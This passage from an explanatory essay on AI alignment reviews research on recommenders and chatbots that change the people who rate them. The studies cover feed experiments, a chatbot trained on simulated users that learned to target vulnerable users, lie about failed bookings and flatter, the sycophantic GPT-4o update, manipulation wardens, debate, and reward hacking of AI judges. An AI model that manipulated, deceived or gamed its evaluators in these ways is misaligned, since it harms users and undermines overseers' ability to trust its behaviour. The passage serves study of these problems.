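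Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is strong evidence against the idea that echo chambers quickly radicalise people, but it does not rule out a shift of 0.05 standard deviations. Political content also made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw on Facebook.

Both experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used these platforms, often for years. If the algorithms had already caused a lasting shift in their opinions, switching the algorithms off would have no visible effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this by also switching an algorithm on. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for an average of seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

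Among these 1,206 people, switching to the algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they were towards the other side.

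Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. This changed what users would see without the algorithm. The chronological feed would now show them 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from people who kept the default. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and similar traits made little difference, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

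In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed's content more selectively. They recruited 1,256 US users of X in summer 2024 and gave them a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them. After three days without changes, some participants saw far fewer such posts for a week and others saw more.

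Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of growth in partisan hostility in the US. Both results were only just statistically significant. It is slightly odd that adding a modest number of hostile posts (23%) had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them (91%). The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

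| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm switched off | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no change in hostility |
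| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down | 1 week | 2.11 points warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts added | 1 week | 2.48 points colder towards the other party |

These results are more consistent than they first appear. A feed can change what people think, but removing it doesn't necessarily reverse the change, and the size of the effect depends on the platform and on what the feed promotes. The evidence that this influence lasts is weaker than the evidence that it exists, because it comes mainly from a single experiment on one platform over one summer.

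It is also unclear how the effects build up. Philine Widmer, who worked on the seven-week X study, told the psychology news site PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual conventions but had appeared in weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years. The University of St.Gallen, where her co-author Roland Hodler works, suggests that party loyalties may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the effect could equally level off once people have followed the accounts they like.

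The news site should test the recommender on new readers. If it instead withdraws the recommender from people who have used it for years, it may find no effect even though the recommender changed them long ago. The site should also measure opinions directly, because engagement figures may not clearly show a change. In the experiment with hostile posts, people's feelings changed, but their reposts, likes and time spent on X didn't change significantly.

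These experiments measure what a feed does to people, but they don't show whether an algorithm had learned to shift its users because doing so raised its score. An accidental effect would look the same. The experiments also provide little evidence about user-base shifts, since their participants already used the platforms and they didn't measure who joined or left because of the feed.

### Which shifts are undesired?

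Suppose the site runs a perfect experiment and learns that its recommender makes readers more conservative. Some people will call this manipulation, others will say readers are finally hearing views the press used to leave out, and the same data will support both reactions.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to make progress without defining a good shift. They list a few kinds of change that seem fairly trustworthy, which they call *safe shifts*, and flag for investigation any recommender whose effects are very different.

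Carroll and colleagues propose two standards. One is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. The other is how her preferences would have changed "naturally", which ideally means the preferences she would develop if she had access to everything and could take it all in. Nobody can observe those preferences, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the ones she would develop if a recommender chose items at random.

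To measure the departure, they ask how much the articles she chose would have appealed to her under the safe preferences. If $x_t$ describes the article she picks at time $t$, $u_t$ her actual preferences and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the safe ones, the distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where each product is the value she gets from the article. Suppose that an angry column was worth 0.2 to a reader when she joined the site and is worth 0.9 to her now. Each one she picks adds 0.7 to the distance from her initial preferences. If random articles would have raised the value to 0.4, it adds only 0.5 to the distance from natural ones.

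The site's records don't show preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues estimate them from choices. They train a model on records of what people saw and picked. The model estimates a reader's current preferences, and a fixed formula uses that estimate to predict her choices. The researchers can then check these predictions against her real choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have it offer articles to a simulated reader, use the model to predict her choice, add that choice to her history and repeat. Running the same procedure with random articles gives an estimate of her natural preferences.

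They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by the users' initial preferences, their choices had a value of −0.08 with the planning recommender and 1.99 with the short-sighted one. By the natural standard, the values were −1.09 and 2.01. Both standards therefore flagged the planning recommender, even though it scored higher on engagement. Training it to respect the two standards reduced its engagement score to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which they call slight.

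The estimates were good enough to rank recommenders but not to show that one was safe. For a planning recommender trained on the model's simulated users, the model predicted a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Real people would be harder to predict. The researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users. The method needs a sufficiently accurate formula for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they use "preferences" to mean whatever explains a person's immediate choices, which may be a poor guide to what she wants in the long run.

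An obvious objection is that people often change for good reasons. A reader who knew nothing about interest rates may come to enjoy articles about them because the recommender found a series that explained them well. Judged by her initial preferences, this change would count against the recommender. It might also count against it under the natural standard, since random articles would probably never have led her there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will penalise some harmless recommenders.

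False reassurance seems a more serious problem than false alarms. If most of the site's columns are angry, a random selection of articles may make readers angrier, and a recommender that does the same could pass the test. Switching off the algorithm isn't neutral either. When Guess and colleagues gave people a chronological feed, they saw more untrustworthy content than before. Initial preferences are only what the reader wanted when the site began keeping records, after years of using other feeds.

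Another approach is to judge a shift by how it came about. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that predicts collisions and prevents them by warning drivers. It changes its own inputs, but in the way its designers wanted. By contrast, repeating a fake news story makes people find it more accurate. Repetition isn't evidence, so a belief acquired this way is suspect even if it is true. How a shift came about is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation than its distance from a baseline is, but it is harder to measure, because an experiment that compares two feeds measures the total change without separating the effect of good arguments from that of repetition.

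The site could reduce the problem by measuring outcomes that people of different politics already agree are good or bad. Almost everyone would consider it harmful if readers came to believe more false claims, and the Facebook experiments measured both false beliefs and political knowledge. The editor could choose such measures before anyone sees the results, and include the readers who left. But she has no agreed measure for the direction of readers' politics.

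## What happens when the agent can change the person who gives the feedback?

After eight months of increasingly angry columns, the news editor may see them as normal and approve a feed that she would have rejected in the first week. If so, her marks are wrong partly because the columns the agent showed her have changed how she judges, and not only because she lacks facts, time or skill.

### The path from behaviour to feedback

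Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, who described delicate parts of the world, analyse such problems with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. For human feedback the important part of the diagram is a short chain:

$$\text{behaviour} \;\rightarrow\; \text{evaluator's beliefs and mood} \;\rightarrow\; \text{feedback}$$

An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it can score higher by influencing that variable. This is possible only if a path of arrows, all pointing forwards, leads from the agent's behaviour through the variable to its score. If such a path exists, whether the agent has the incentive depends on the size of the effects. The editor's mood is on such a path, for instance, but the agent gains nothing by influencing it if she gives the same marks in every mood.

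Designers can't remove either arrow and still use her judgement. She has to see the behaviour before she can judge it, and her feedback would be worthless if it didn't depend on what she thought. (They can try to train an agent that makes no use of the path, which is a different kind of remedy.)

A single interaction is enough to create an incentive to change the person giving feedback. Suppose 30% of calm readers and 40% of indignant readers give an article a thumbs-up. A plain headline makes 10% of readers indignant, and an angry headline on the same article makes 60% indignant. Overall, 31% of readers give the plain version a thumbs-up and 36% give the angry version one. Training on these ratings favours the angry headline, although the article is no better.

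An agent can learn to influence the person giving feedback without any intent to deceive, as with the agent that learned to hide failed installations. Krueger and colleagues found that agents trained with ordinary methods rarely exploit influence that is rewarded only in later rounds. Influence that takes effect after a person reads a headline and before they rate the article is much easier to learn, because the reward arrives at once.

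The incentive to influence the editor isn't harmful in itself. When the recommender offers a good article and she correctly concludes that it is good, it also wins approval by changing her beliefs. But training rewards any influence that raises the mark, and true information is only one way to raise it.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training leads to the harmful kinds of influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones.

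| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Apparent success (the user can't see that the booking tool has failed) | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and has a good experience | To leave out the bad consequences |
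| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because under their method new behaviour could arise only through random sampling, and the chatbot's safety training made harmful behaviour less likely. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

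Only two of the settings clearly involve changing the user. In the booking setting, the chatbot gives the user a false belief. In the advice setting, it changes what the user does, which changes how they feel when they rate the conversation. In the other two settings, users already want the kind of reply they rate highly, and the chatbot learns to give it.

Not everyone seeking therapy would realistically reward bad advice, so the researchers also tested the therapy setting with a mixed population. The text introducing each user suggested either someone who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, or someone who made independent decisions. Only the first kind rewarded harmful replies. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could do this even when the text didn't describe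 them as gullible, as long as something else in the text set them apart.

Such targeting is hard to notice. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the targeting either, since the chatbot trained with that share of vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

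One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never realise that it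 raised these doubts because a booking had failed, whereas they would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist.

When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Training hadn't involved written reasoning, so it hadn't directly rewarded these justifications. They may not reflect how the chatbot arrived at its replies, but an overseer who relied on them would find a well-meaning explanation for the bad advice.

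The experiments show what training does with exploitable feedback, but they don't measure how much of it real people give. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that a small vulnerable minority is enough to cause the problem, and the 2% result supports this. Paid evaluators are partly protected because a chatbot usually knows nothing about them and can exploit only weaknesses that many people share, whereas users tell it about themselves.

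### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has since trained on real users' ratings, and the consequences became public. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. A sycophantic model tends to flatter or agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

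OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. It also changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

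OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy either, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

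Users' ratings influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. A model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings should do well in such a trial whether or not it has become more useful, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

User feedback also helped reveal the problem within two days, which suggests that some users can recognise flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company's account doesn't establish how much more users liked the flattering version, or whether that version changed them.

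### Do people rate flattery more highly?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot.

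Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. After the conversations about real conflicts, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other participants did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Many participants called the flattering models fair or objective.

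On the seven-point scales used for those conversations, flattery raised the quality rating by only 0.46 points but raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.03. The experiments don't show that people gave better ratings because their opinion of themselves had improved, but training would favour the flattering reply either way.

The study compared only endorsement and criticism, because participants tended to take neutral replies as endorsement. It therefore can't separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used an unmodified model as a middle case. Its 200 participants each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and the fourth was given no special instructions.

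On five-point scales, users rated the accurate version lower than the unmodified model by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But the flattering versions scored no higher than the unmodified model, possibly because it was already agreeable. On one benchmark, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a model that the user's view didn't influence.

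In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accurate version still gave the right answer at the end in 81.9% of cases, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most flattering version. The people who rated the models weren't part of this test, so Naveed and Fain can't say that anyone preferred wrong answers. In their other study, 198 people each revised emails using one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

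*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) gives more direct evidence that people like flattery only up to a point. It reports that people rated neutral or mildly affirming replies higher than critical or openly flattering ones.

These studies suggest that training on average approval would push a critical chatbot towards agreement but stop well before the extremes of the simulations. This is less reassuring for a chatbot that adapts to each user, because it can flatter people strongly if they enjoy it and give everyone else a milder version. The limit may also depend on the topic. When participants in the five-level study considered conflicts in personal relationships, they found the most extreme flattery warmer than the level below it.

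Tone might explain part of the low ratings for accuracy. Naveed and Fain changed agreement and tone together, so a more tactful version might have been rated higher. But Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from endorsement and found that warmth made little difference to the ratings.

Ratings from ordinary use suggest the same thing, though they are harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

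The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Some conversations also contained signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In these, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave better ratings than average, but those who had acted on the chatbot's words or accepted its value judgements gave much worse ratings and often expressed regret. Users seem to have lowered their ratings mainly when they had noticed the harm.

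People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, so this doesn't prove that disempowering replies cause good ratings. Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies. They chose among up to 32 replies to each prompt using a reward model they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones. A broader reward can thus remove most of the bias towards disempowering replies in raw thumbs-up ratings, although this one did little to reduce such replies either.

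### How far a conversation can move someone

Flattery mostly confirms what people already think. An agent that could change their minds would have more ways to raise its score, and current AI systems are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person.

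The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further, online workers 4.7 points and elite debaters 8.3 points, even though the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

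The AI systems' advantage came largely from writing faster and writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

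These systems had instructions to persuade, and participants rated the proposals right after the conversations. The experiments therefore measure how well AI systems can persuade people when asked, and don't show that an agent trained on approval would try to. But they do mean we can't rely on people being too hard for such an agent to persuade. If the editor could ask the recommender to explain its choices, it might argue for them better than a champion debater could, and her mark would depend on how the discussion went.

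### Whose judgement counts?

The definition of true value assumes that the evaluator has one standard. If the agent changes what she wants, she has at least two, and better information about the agent's behaviour doesn't show which one to use.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Suppose the assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her of her diet. It soothes her worries, and she ends up truly satisfied with a habit that would have horrified her at the start. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, wouldn't help, because she is satisfied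 in the long term.

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If $\theta_t$ is her state of mind at time $t$ and $x_t$ is what happens then, two natural objectives are

$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t)$$

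One objective scores each moment by what the person giving feedback wants at that moment. A recommender that maximises clicks over time does roughly this, since each click reflects the reader's current tastes. Another objective scores every moment by what the person wanted at the beginning. A company does something like this if it learns a reward model from her early feedback and never updates it.

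Both can go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first one, so it scores −100. After that he likes them, and each scores +100. Over $T$ rounds the total is

$$-100 + 100(T-1)$$

If leaving the user alone is worth 0, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is the better choice whenever there are more than two rounds. Judging by his initial preferences prevents this only if he wasn't a conspiracy theorist already. If he was, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences, which keeps encouraging the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed at the start.

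They compared eight possible standards. Each either favours some influence that seems clearly undesirable or is so cautious that, in many situations, the best thing for the agent to do is nothing. For example, if an agent were allowed to influence someone only when every version of that person it could create would approve, it could hardly introduce anyone to opera. Some people who now love opera would once have refused to go, and others would come out hating it.

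Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

### Teaching, argument and manipulation

Good teachers change people, and so do people who win arguments honestly. A student may hate her first statistics lesson and enjoy all the later ones, and we don't call this manipulation. Yet her ratings could be the same as Bob's, −100 followed by a long run of +100s. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence in their example look desirable. A rule therefore can't separate the two cases if it uses only the earlier and later selves' ratings of the outcome, and not how the change came about.

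The most obvious difference is that the student has learned things that are true, and Bob presumably hasn't. Sharma and colleagues similarly judge whether a change in behaviour is disempowering by whether it leaves the person with accurate beliefs, and with judgements and actions that fit the person's own values. By values they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, which helps with Alice if she still values her health and has only stopped worrying. It helps less if she has stopped caring about her health, because her actions would fit her new values but conflict with her old ones, and we would again have to choose between her earlier and later selves.

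Another difference is whether the influence depends on the person's own reasoning. A proof persuades a student only if she can follow it, and she can reject it if she finds a mistake. An angry headline can make a reader angry whether or not the article gives her a reason to be. One practical test is whether the influence would still work if the person understood how it worked. A lesson would, but a chatbot's praise has much less effect once you know that it praises everyone.

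It is hard to apply this test just by telling people more. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. The first group trusted the reply less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. However, knowing that a machine wrote the praise isn't the same as knowing that it praises everybody. The persuasion experiments are a harder case. The AI systems persuaded people by giving them information about the subject, as honest argument does, but a reader who receives nearly 300 words at once has little chance to check them.

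Consent can also matter. The student signed up for the course knowing that it would change how she thinks, and Alice asked in advance for her later requests to be refused. Respecting such agreements gives the earlier self some authority without forbidding all change. But people seldom agree beforehand to let a news site alter their opinions, and their agreement means less if the site has already influenced them.

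These distinctions would help the editor with many of her marks. She can approve a column that taught readers something true about parking fines and reject one that only made them angry. But she would still have to decide whether filling a feed with accurate, well-argued columns that all favour one side is teaching or manipulation. Readers who changed their minds would say they had learned something, though their earlier selves might have objected.

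## Can AI assistance or later feedback make the judgement reliable?

So far the editor has marked her weekly sample alone, before anyone knew how the feed would affect its readers. Another AI system could help her by pointing out faults in the feed (critique), or two systems could argue about it in front of her (debate). Someone could split her question into easier ones (decomposition), or she could wait to mark the sample until the feed's effects are clear (delay). Researchers group critique, debate and decomposition under *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task they are judging.

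### A critic beside the evaluator

A critic is a model that checks the agent's work for faults and reports them to the evaluator. This helps when a fault is hard to find but easy to recognise. An evaluator may overlook one bad line in a thousand lines of code, but if the critic points out the line and gives an input that makes the program fail, she can run it and see the failure.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a helper of this kind on people whom an AI system was trying to manipulate. Each of the 120 participants talked to an AI system about four decisions, such as which of two candidates to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the system had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to pick the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a less capable model that followed the conversation and could send them private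 warnings but couldn't block anything.

The manipulative system succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was largest for investments (45 points) and smallest for hiring (19 points, which was not statistically significant). The warden also raised false alarms. With the warden, people who talked to an honest system were 8.6 points less likely to make the appropriate decision, partly because the warden wrongly flagged ordinary talk about the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

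Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. It prevented about 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and about 9 good ones per 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, it is worth using only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. Where manipulation is rarer, it is worth using only if it raises fewer false alarms or if manipulation is much more harmful than excessive caution.

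The helper apparently doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches. In simulations where language models played the users, manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a helper, 13.5% with a helper no more capable than the user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. These simulations are only a rough guide to how people would respond, because no single model predicted people's choices well.

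A more serious limitation is that the manipulator was only following instructions and had not been trained against the warden. An agent trained on scores from evaluators who have a warden would keep the tactics the warden misses, much as the programming model that Wen and colleagues trained kept the bugs easy tests miss.

People who check an AI system's answers face a different difficulty, which is that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied evaluators who knew that a model was correct most of the time but not always. They argue that researchers should test whether an oversight method beats simply accepting what the model says. This is harder than it sounds. If the model is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. Suppose a critic helps her catch half the errors, but she also rejects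 a tenth of the correct answers. She is now right only 86% of the time. (Accepting everything is useless for training, of course, because the agent would get the same mark whatever it did.)

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work. They found that the evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

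At the news site, a critic could point out that the column on parking fines quotes only angry drivers and leaves out where the money goes. But the articles don't show that moderate readers have left, so a critic that sees only the editor's weekly sample can't detect this any better than she can. It needs records of who arrived and who stopped visiting, and ideally a comparison group without the recommender. It could then warn her that the share of moderates had fallen from 50% to 20%, though she would still have to decide which readers the site should have kept.

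### Two models before a judge

A critic can also be wrong or misleading, and the evaluator may have no other source to check it against. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which an opposing model can challenge every claim. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, a judge decides which answer is right, and training can reward the winner. Proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

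In early tests, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts, but later debates did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants began with a mistaken view. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Before the debate, 41.3% of participants picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In a comparison condition that stands in for ordinary RLHF, a single model defended one statement, true or false, and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy in that condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

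The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is small enough that the true figure could plausibly be between 47% and 68%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the comparison group, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point difference between the groups at the end could easily be due to chance.

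Participants' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, but only 28% of participants were that confident. Carro and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts, giving confident ones more weight. The combined verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so most of the rise came from the debate rather than from combining verdicts. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Training an agent only on confident verdicts would reward it for making people confident even when they are wrong.

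A single adviser can make people more confident in a wrong judgement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, the adviser raised confidence by 20.0%, compared with 9.9% for a debate.

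Human judges are slow and expensive, so much of the research uses a weaker AI model instead. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its data are consistent with this. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5, which argued the debates, presumably knew more than Gemma. The judge must also be able to follow the arguments.

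None of Carro and colleagues' debaters had trained against their judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this kind of training in RLAIF, which is RLHF with an AI judge in place of people. A model trained on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, while a weaker model judged its solutions. With only the judge, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance suffered. When a critic trained alongside the model and attacked its solutions, the judge stayed reliable throughout. At its peak, the version with the critic recovered 45% of the performance gap, where 0% normally means no better than a weak baseline and 100% means as good as the best available training.

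According to Carro and colleagues, this was the first evidence that debate training reduces such exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's marks. The evidence comes from mathematics, where the researchers could see when the judge was wrong. The debate training also needed careful balancing, because without constraints on the players, the critic was liable to exploit the judge as well.

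In a debate about the news feed, one model could defend the recommender while the other argued that it was driving moderates away. If both had the visitor records, the editor would probably learn more than she does from her sample, because each side would gain by pointing out figures that the other had omitted. Debate is less suited to deciding which readership is better, because if no answer counts as right, the editor may choose the side whose politics she shares.

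### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The honest side of a debate usually wins by pointing to the other side's mistake, so it has to find the mistake first. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. The honest debater can say only that one of the steps must be wrong. If the judge checks one step at random, she has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, even if she never misjudges a step. She also can't reject every long argument, because many sound ones are long.

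*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules under which the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. A *prover* breaks its claim into steps, and an *estimator* estimates the probability that each step is true. The prover then picks a step and argues that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99%. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to show that any one estimate is wrong.

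The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. It also proves that an honest prover can always win if it can break its claim into solvable steps and the argument is *stable*, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion much.

Many long arguments are unstable. A conclusion that needs 100 independent steps to be true is 99% likely if each step is 99.99% likely, but only 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. The rules reject a claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it, even if the claim is true. Rejecting true claims is the right way for a safety check to err, but an agent doing research could lose a lot of correct results. The theorems also describe idealised debaters, and don't show how well a person would judge such a debate.

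### Splitting the question

An evaluator who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge small parts of it. If a part is too hard, she can split it further. A rule or another AI system then combines her verdicts.

Mathematics suits this approach well because solutions already come in steps. But people still disagree about the steps, as Uesato and colleagues found when raters checked the reasoning behind correct answers.

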